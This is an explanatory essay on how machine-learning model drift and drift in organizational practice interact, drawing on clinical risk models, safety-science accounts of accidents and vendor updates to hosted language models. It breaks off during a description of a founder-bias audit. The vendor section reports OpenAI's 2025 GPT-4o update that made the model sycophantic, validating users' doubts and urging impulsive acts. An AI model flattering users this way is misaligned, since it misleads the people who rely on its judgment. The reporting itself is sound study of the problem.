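# How Machine-Learning Model Drift and Organizational Drift Interact

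## Model drift and organizational drift defined

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behavior from past examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use such models to sort cases, usually with a person checking the output. Model drift is a change in a model's accuracy or behavior after it goes into use. Organizational drift is a gradual change in the habits of the people who work with the model, until they no longer follow the practices on which the system's safety assessment was based. Computer scientists have studied model drift, mostly with mathematics and experiments, while sociologists and safety engineers have studied organizational drift, mostly through accidents. There is little direct evidence about the two together.

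In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a hospital uses a model to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. The model scores each X-ray and flags those with high scores, and a radiologist then reviews every X-ray along with the model's output. The hospital's written procedure requires the radiologist to read the image before looking at the score, record a verdict, and send any disagreement with the model to a second radiologist. A committee approved this arrangement based on the results of a trial that lasted a few weeks. Those results depended on the model, the patients and the radiologists' habits during the trial.

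### Changes in the data

Write X for the input the model receives (here an X-ray) and Y for the correct answer (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

A predictive model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an answer Y given an input X. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, defines three kinds of change. In data drift, often called covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

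Suppose that the only relevant feature of an X-ray is whether it shows a shadow on the lung. During the hospital's trial, 10% of patients have pneumonia. Shadows appear on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. Shadows therefore appear on 17% of all X-rays (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10), and 47% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia (0.08 / 0.17).

Data drift would occur if a nearby clinic started forwarding its X-rays that show a shadow. The hospital would see more shadows, but a shadow would be as likely to indicate pneumonia as before. Label shift would occur if the share of patients with pneumonia rose to 30% in a bad winter, while the disease looked the same on X-rays. Concept drift would occur if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that patients with the same X-rays were diagnosed with it less often.

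| | X-rays with a shadow | Pneumonia among patients with a shadow | Pneumonia among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 17% | 47% | 10% |
| Data drift | 31% | 47% | 16% |
| Label shift | 31% | 77% | 30% |
| Concept drift | 17% | 30% | 7% |

Someone who only counted shadows could not tell the forwarded X-rays from the bad winter, and would miss the new definition. In the data drift row, the model is as good as it was, but if it flags every shadow, a radiologist now has to deal with nearly twice as many flags per hundred X-rays.

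Label shift also changes P(Y|X), in this case from 47% to 77%, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which compares methods for estimating how common each class is, lists it as doing so. On a loose definition, that makes label shift a form of concept drift, but the two are worth separating because label shift is easier to correct. Using Bayes' rule, the hospital can multiply the old odds of pneumonia by the change in the background odds. For a patient with a shadow, the old odds were 0.89 to 1. The background odds have risen from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86, so the new odds are 3.43 to 1, a probability of 77%. The hospital can make this correction without retraining the model if it knows the new prevalence, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) generalizes an established algorithm for estimating it. With concept drift, if the relation between X and Y can change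 in any way at all, the hospital cannot learn the new relation from old data and needs new, correctly labeled cases.

The kind of change to expect depends partly on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) links the factorization P(Y)P(X|Y) to problems where the label causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. Label shift is a natural concern in these problems. Where the inputs cause the label, the natural factorization is P(X)P(Y|X), and a change in P(X) alone is easier to imagine. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors while its customer base slowly changes. The same paper proposes the term "pure covariate drift" for cases in which P(Y|X) does not change. The separate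 term is useful because a change in P(X) often brings other changes.

Terms vary between authors. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X,Y), so a paper that reports concept drift in this sense may have found only a change in inputs. Covariate shift is also called population drift, and label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give the consensus of a working group at the UK medicines regulator. They class concept drift as model drift, and covariate shift and label shift as data drift. They also count a manufacturer's change of decision threshold as concept drift, although moving a threshold does not change the relation between X-rays and pneumonia. Some authors use "model drift"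 only when the model's weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed. Here the term also covers changes that a vendor makes to how it serves a model under an unchanged name (version drift) or to which model the name refers to (product drift).

Real cases seldom fit the table's categories neatly. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening model in which the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, even though the model was the same. They class this as covariate drift, and the distribution of pixel values had changed. But because the update changed the images and not the women, a given pattern of pixels probably no longer carried the same chance of cancer, in which case P(Y|X) had changed too.

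### Changes in the work

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) starts from the fact that workers hardly ever follow rules to the letter. People who write instructions usually have one task in mind, but workers have to handle several under time pressure. Rasmussen noted that when civil servants do follow every rule exactly, they do so as a form of strike.

Rules therefore leave people some freedom in how to do the job, and Rasmussen pictured this freedom as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Inside the space, people vary how they work from day to day. These variations would have no overall direction without two steady pressures. Management pushes to lower costs, and workers discover which ways of working take less effort.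 Together, these pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overload and toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it up.

At the hospital, a radiologist whose flagged X-rays have risen from 17 to 31 in every hundred will eventually notice that looking at the score first saves time. The head of department, short of staff in January, may decide that only serious disagreements need a second reading. Neither change does any visible harm. Rasmussen thought this typical of systems with several layers of protection, because a breach in one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. How far one person can safely relax a check therefore depends on which checks other people have already relaxed, and nobody can see all of them. The paper's example is the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, which people in charge of ship design, cargo, passengers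 and schedules had all helped make possible while saving money or time in their own departments.

Rasmussen also expected people to use up any extra safety margin engineers gave them. If he was right, a more accurate model may improve safety less than expected from its test results, because radiologists who trust it will check it less. But this is an inference from industrial work, and Rasmussen's paper has no data on settings like the hospital.

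Cost and workload explain why practice changes, but not how competent people can see a warning and decide that all is well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that question by examining the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they discussed the problem openly and tried to fix it, at one point with a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the evidence looked at the time. Some signals were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by one with little or no damage. Some were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others had become routine, and erosion occurred so regularly that it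 began to look like a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a violation.

Two features of NASA kept the process going. The agency had developed what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which it could not relax schedules or budgets to thoroughly analyze an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. It also had what she calls structural secrecy, in which the layout of the organization obscured how serious a problem was, without anyone concealing it. The formal review before each launch was open and adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they ratified the engineers' view. Staff were reassured by having followed all the rules. Seventeen years later, after many reforms, NASA lost *Columbia*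 because of foam debris, a problem with much the same history.

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, uses "drift into failure" to mean a slow, incremental movement of operations toward the edge of their safety envelope. The main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000. On that type of aircraft, a nut travels up and down a long screw to move the horizontal tail, and the nut's thread had worn out for lack of grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the screw and nut every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had reached 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the airline switched to greasing them every eight months, or about every 2,550 flight hours. The interval between checks for thread wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each step was small and made sense to the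 people who took it. In Dekker's account, nobody broke a rule in making these extensions, and the regulator agreed to the changes to the wear check.

In this case, the written procedure itself had drifted. An inspector who compared the airline's schedule with the approved schedule in 1999 would have found that they matched. (When people depart from a written procedure that hasn't changed, the usual name is Scott Snook's "practical drift".) Organizational drift therefore has to mean distance from the practice that someone originally judged to be safe, whatever the current manual contains.

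### Whether drift is only hindsight

Nearly all of this evidence comes from accidents, and anyone who works backward from an accident will find a series of decisions leading up to it. Investigators do not study the airlines that stretched their maintenance intervals and never lost an aircraft, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends badly. Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, concedes that such drift is "easy to see and depict in retrospect". *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) is harsher, calling the idea "mystifying" and objecting to measuring people against a supposedly optimal way of working set in advance. A post on the SafetyRisk blog, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, criticizes a study that found drift in the three years before the Pike River mine disaster, and asks in effect why the account should begin there and not earlier.

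The objection is a good one against the words "into failure" but has less force against "drift". The greasing intervals were on paper, with dates, so anybody could have worked out in 1995 that the airline had moved from 300 hours to 1,600, though not whether 1,600 was too many. An observer can therefore establish organizational drift before any accident, as long as there is a record of the original practice, without knowing where the drift is heading. Some of it will be harmless or even useful, as when a radiologist drops a pointless form and has more time for difficult images.

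Applying these ideas to the companies that build AI raises the same difficulty. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The paper finds all four at the leading AI laboratories, on evidence that includes safety researchers who resigned in public and companies that write and enforce their own safety policies. But Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy, and they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest a partial test. Policy revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitors'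 moves if it is normalizing deviance. Nobody had run that test when they wrote, and the paper is about firms that develop models, while the hospital only uses one.

### Four combinations

According to Rotalinti and colleagues, a medical device regulator requires evidence that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use throughout its life. Those conditions include what the radiologists do with the model's output, so the requirement covers both the model and how they use it. Either the model or its use can change while the other stays the same. In the table, a model counts as changing if its accuracy or behavior has changed for any reason, including when the input data changed but the weights did not.

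| Model | Practice | At the hospital | What the approval assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Same model, similar patients, radiologists read the image first | That things will stay this way |
| Changing | Fixed | New scanner software alters the images | That reviewers catch the extra errors, or that someone notices and corrects the model |
| Fixed | Changing | Radiologists look at the score first | That reviewers still find errors as often as they did in the trial |
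| Changing | Changing | Both of these at once | That checking the model and checking the work separately is enough |

Regulators have thought most about models that change while the practice around them stays the same. A manufacturer can file what US regulators call a predetermined change control plan, which lists the modifications it expects to make to a model and describes how it will validate them and reverse them if they go wrong. Because the plan deals with the device, it would not cover a change in the order in which radiologists look at things.

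Dekker's 2013 chapter describes a fixed model amid changing practice, although the model is a formula and not a product of machine learning. In 2000 David Li published the Gaussian copula, an equation that estimates how likely two loans are to default together and reduces their connection to a single correlation number. It was elegant and worked well in isolation. The equation stayed the same while banks, ratings agencies and regulators adopted it and, by Dekker's account, stopped looking at the quality of the underlying mortgages because they thought the number was enough.

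The case now fits the last row of the table. House prices stopped rising, and loans that had seemed largely independent began to default together, so the correlations used in the equation no longer held. By then few of its users still examined the loans themselves, the one check that might have revealed this. Dekker reconstructed all this after the crash, so the objection about hindsight applies to this account as it does to others. Still, it shows how a change in practice can leave people without a way to notice a change in the model.

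## How a fixed model loses accuracy as its data change

A model can keep the same weights and the same alert threshold and still raise more false alarms, simply because the condition it detects has become rarer. For a prevalence π, a sensitivity s (the share of cases that the model flags) and a false positive rate f (the share of healthy patients that it flags), the formula is

share of alerts that are correct = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

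At the hospital, s is 80% and f is 10%, which made 47% of alerts correct during the trial. Suppose label shift lowers the prevalence from 10% to 3% in summer. The share of correct alerts, also called the positive predictive value, falls to 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.097), or 20%. The share of false alerts rises from about half to four in five, although the model separates sick patients from healthy ones exactly as well as before.

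An organization's own decisions can cause the same drop. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the figure rose to 136, although it was 22 among the original kind of patients.

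### A national risk score, 2016 to 2020

The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates how likely each veteran in primary care is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5, which was trained on records from 2016 and went into use in January 2019. They used its original weights to score each veteran's record every December from 2016 to 2020, producing nearly 28 million scores for 7.2 million people, and checked the outcomes the following March. They looked for slow change between 2016 and 2018, a sudden shock between 2019 and 2020, and the combined effect over the whole period.

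The agency converts the probabilities into percentile ranks, and several of its offices treat everyone at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk. The algorithm therefore flags one veteran in ten each year, regardless of how healthy veterans are as a group. In the table, every column except the last shows percentages of all veterans.

| Year of score | Flagged, had the outcome | Flagged, did not | Missed cases | All cases | Share of flags that were correct |
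|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.82 | 8.17 | 1.94 | 3.76 | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 1.87 | 8.13 | 2.01 | 3.88 | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 1.84 | 8.15 | 2.04 | 3.89 | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 1.57 | 8.42 | 1.56 | 3.13 | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 1.42 | 8.57 | 1.54 | 2.97 | 14.2% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change on any measure between 2016 and 2018. Over the whole period, the share of correct flags fell by 4 percentage points and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which they estimate added 18,288 false positives. The algorithm still caught about 48% of cases.

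The fall in prevalence, from 3.76% to 2.97%, explains nearly all of this loss. If the algorithm had kept catching the same share of cases as in 2016, that fall would have lowered the share of correct flags to 14.4%, close to the actual figure of 14.2%. The researchers also identified 19 inputs that had shifted markedly, many of them measures of how veterans used care, such as office visits and telephone consultations. Retraining the algorithm without these inputs did not reduce the drift, which is consistent with this explanation.

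It is less clear why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues connect the change with the pandemic, but the biggest drop, from 3.89% to 3.13%, came with the December 2019 scores. Those scores covered the next 90 days, which ended in March 2020. The pandemic disrupted American hospitals only in the last few weeks of that period, so it can hardly be the whole explanation. The outcome also depends partly on people's decisions. A veteran flagged by the model who would have gone into a hospital in 2016 but stayed at home in 2020 counts as a false positive, even if equally ill.

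The agency's managers could easily have missed the decline. One of its quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Over the same two years, false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who received a visit.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Kolla and colleagues also found that the algorithm ranked veterans as well as before, but its probabilities for the highest-risk groups no longer matched what happened to them. A model's ability to rank patients, called discrimination, is separate from the accuracy of its probabilities. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not.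 A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss large errors in the probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although doctors would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

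Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, analysts fit a line to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds):

observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope is b, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme: too high for the patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. With an intercept of −0.36, for example, the true odds are 30% lower than predicted, so a prediction of 20% corresponds to a real risk of about 15%.

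If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same, the calibration intercept moves and AUROC does not, since AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. Studies that apply an old model to later data often find a similar pattern. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a 2016 model of severe tooth loss lost little AUROC by 2024 (0.864 to 0.850), while actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of the number predicted. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that the AUROC and slope of a 2015 score held steady through 2023. Its intercept rose from −0.27 in 2017 to 0.03 in 2021, then fell to −0.15 in 2023, so calibration does not always drift in one direction. Both studies used survey data, not a system in daily use.

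A shifted intercept is easier to correct than outdated weights. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a Polish registry of intensive-care patients, distinguishes "level drift", which an analyst can correct by re-estimating the baseline risk, from "structural drift", in which the weights are out of date. Of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled each other out.

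Poor calibration does harm when it puts patients on the wrong side of a threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model from 2008–2010 with an alert threshold of 10% risk. Per 100 intensive-care patients in 2017–2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance.

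Such losses are common but not inevitable. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years. AUROC did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models were as useful for decisions as before. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic either. By contrast, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused a different sepsis model in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many alerts. Several of the German study's researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, so they had an interest in the result.

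### How record-keeping alters a model's inputs

In all these cases, the patients or the outcome could have changed. But a clinical model receives patients' records, which can change while the patients stay the same. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that every entry reflects somebody's decision to collect that information at that moment. Workflow-induced drift is a change in a model's inputs, or in their meaning, caused by changes in how an organization records, times or routes its work.

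Late charting is the simplest case. Suppose the hospital has a second model, which estimates every half hour which ward patients will need intensive care.

1. At 2:00 p.m. a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and finds it low, but has no time to enter the reading.
2. At 2:30 the model runs. It finds no new reading and uses the last one, a normal value from the morning. The risk score comes out low.
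3. At 2:45 the nurse enters the reading and gives the time of measurement as 2:00.
4. Months later, an analyst tests the model on the stored record. The low reading now appears to have been available at 2:00, so the model gives a high score and seems to work.

A delay of this length is common. In *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, readings took 45 minutes on average to reach the record without wireless monitoring and 4 minutes with it. If the developers trained the model on data with the same delay, the delay does not reduce its accuracy further. Drift begins when the delay changes, for instance because a ward loses a nurse and the remaining nurses start to leave charting until the end of the shift.

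*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared live and stored data at the University of Michigan, using a model that estimates a patient's daily risk of a *C. difficile* infection. The model ran live for a year with its scores hidden from clinical staff. Its AUROC was 0.767 on the data that had arrived live and 0.783 on the same patients' data from the research database, a small difference that was not statistically significant. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two versions at least once. Flags for abnormal laboratory results could appear up to a day after the results themselves, and doctors often cancelled or changed medication orders, so the team switched to records of doses given, which are more stable. Between the previous year's stored data and those from the year of the live run, AUROC did not fall, but the average squared error of the probabilities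 rose from 0.163 to 0.186, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of calibration.

A new form or record system can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model that takes heart rate from code 211 would then have no heart rate for any patient. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier years of these records and tested them on later years. The AUROC of one model for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. When they grouped old and new codes under the same clinical concept, the largest drop was 0.06.

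Staff would probably notice a failure on that scale, but a change in habits is harder to see. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ward patients deteriorate, and that doctors order a certain blood test for 80 of them and for 180 of the other 900. A patient without a test result then has a 2.7% risk (20 of 740), because doctors tend to test the patients they are worried about. Now suppose that doctors order half as many tests in both groups to save the hospital money. The patients are no sicker than before, but one without a result now has a 6.9% risk (60 of 870), and the model still estimates 2.7%. This one change causes data drift, because fewer patients have a result and P(X) changes, and concept drift, because patients without a result are now at higher risk and P(Y|X) changes.

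*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls such a change in the pattern of missing inputs "missingness shift" and notes that it can cancel any accuracy a model gained from that pattern. One remedy is to build models that ignore which tests doctors ordered and when. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this by training models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and applying them to patients admitted on weekends. The models that ignored the pattern transferred less well than one that explicitly modeled the timing and choice of tests. The change from weekdays to weekends is mild and regular, though, and the result may not hold when a hospital rewrites its rules for ordering tests.

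### Four clinical systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) comes closest of these studies to observing a model and its organization together. It followed four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months and recorded both their accuracy and the state of the data they received. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory results, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Their weights, input definitions, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same throughout. Each cell below gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

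| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

If System A assigns two patients risks of 50% and 5%, it puts the first patient's odds at 19 times the second's. With a slope of 0.71, the first patient's odds are actually about 8 times as high. Anyone watching only the AUROC of Systems A and B in the first six months would have seen a drop of 0.01, well within the margin of error, while their slopes fell by 0.13. System D is a partial exception because its AUROC fell early and, by the end, had fallen the most.

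Kopanitsa then compared changes in the calibration slope with changes in several indicators. The coefficients are standardized, and a more negative coefficient means a stronger link between a rise in the indicator and worse calibration. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
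| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| Alert acknowledgments and overrides | −0.07* | −0.06* | no data | no data |

Missing inputs, delay and availability tracked the loss of calibration much better than demographics did. The result held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, and the data problems tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration. The data problems can also be seen immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for System C took two to eight weeks. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and fields that staff fill in as they complete their work, as would happen if staff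 were charting late.

Prevalence mattered far less here than in the veterans' study, but it also changed less, with System A's outcome rate staying between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa therefore warns against concluding that changes in the patient population are irrelevant.

These associations come from one organization and a single-author study, and outsiders cannot check them because the systems are anonymous. Each system has only about two dozen monthly data points. Missing inputs rose over the same months that calibration fell, and any two quantities with steady trends will correlate. The main pooled regression includes a term for time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The two trends could also share a cause. A ward short of nurses may chart late and also send patients to intensive care sooner, which would change the outcome that System A predicts. Kopanitsa describes the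 work as a "conceptual and methodological contribution" and cautions against treating its effect sizes as universal.

The direction of the error is also hard to explain. If the intercepts follow the usual definition, all four models came to overestimate risk, whereas late charting that hides a patient's decline should make them underestimate it. Staff who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted, which would make a model appear to overestimate risk. But then System A's outcome rate should have fallen, and it hardly changed, so its average score must have risen instead. Missing data could raise scores, depending on how a system fills the gaps.

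The estimates for alert overrides count against another simple explanation, that the decline is caused by clinicians increasingly dismissing alerts. If it were, calibration should have been clearly worse when overrides were more common, but in Systems A and B the association was weak and compatible with zero. The test is limited because it covers only two systems, and it is not obvious what counted as an override in System A, which produced a list for the ward team to review. Overrides also measure only how staff respond to a model's output. Staff produce many of its inputs too, and the inputs that went missing in Systems A and B included readings and notes that ward staff had to enter.

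## How vendor updates change a model's behavior

Most of the models in the previous section kept the same weights while the data around them changed. An organization that rents a language model can't be sure the weights will stay the same. Its software sends each request to the vendor's computers with the name of a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and the vendor decides what produces the answer. If the hospital rents a language model to turn radiologists' dictated findings into written reports, the reports can change over a year even though the contract, the prompt and the model name stay the same. Researchers have studied such changes almost entirely by querying models and reading vendors' documents, so most of the evidence is about model drift alone.

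### What can change behind a name

A vendor can most obviously change a model by training its weights further or replacing them, but the same weights can also give different answers. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its output. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI states the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but that Groq, another host, does not. A vendor can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of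 them and a bad update for the third.

Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Microsoft's Azure service applies one by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently on the two services. Routing determines which model receives a request. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records that Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. Vendors also set defaults, such as how long a model reasons when the customer does not specify a setting.

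Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the vendor has changed how it runs, for example by adding a filter or lowering its precision. Product drift occurs when the vendor retires the model or redirects its name to a different one, as Google did. Deepseek-chat is another example of product drift, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months.

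A customer can avoid some product drift by requesting a snapshot, a version of the model that the vendor promises not to change. This works only while the vendor still offers the snapshot, and snapshots protect much less against version drift. Of the vendors Facchini examined, Anthropic promises most firmly that a snapshot will not change, but its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

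*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early measurement, concerned product drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Software that ran the answers unedited would have failed even where the code itself was sound. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the two versions were explicitly different, so the study does not show that a fixed snapshot changed.

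### Two vendors' accounts

A vendor knows what it changed, so its own account can link a cause to an effect in a way that outside tests cannot. But vendors choose which episodes to write about, and they probably choose those that users had already noticed.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

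OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favorable results. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

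According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Anyone who asked it to check a draft decision on the weekend of the update was using a model more inclined to agree than the week before, though its name hadn't changed. Users may find this kind of change hard to spot because undue agreement looks much like confirmation.

Version drift intermittently degraded responses from Anthropic's model Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributes the problem to three bugs. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug to August 5 through September 4. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and its impact increased from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the peak at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another bug affected some requests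 to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and the company later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

Users' complaints about Claude at first looked like normal variation. Software developer Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the bugs and said it never lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand.

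A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the tool appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It fixed the bug on April 10.
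- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and it removed the line on April 20.

The three changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). They affected Claude Code users in different sessions on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A hospital that tested the model only through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though its programmers were having real problems with Claude Code.

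### The same snapshot a year later

In these episodes the vendor eventually explained what it had changed. Facchini used a simulated venture-capital fund to examine what a customer can learn without such an explanation. Models from five vendors read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names covered two genders and six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run submitted 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls. Facchini made 248,400 calls in total, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

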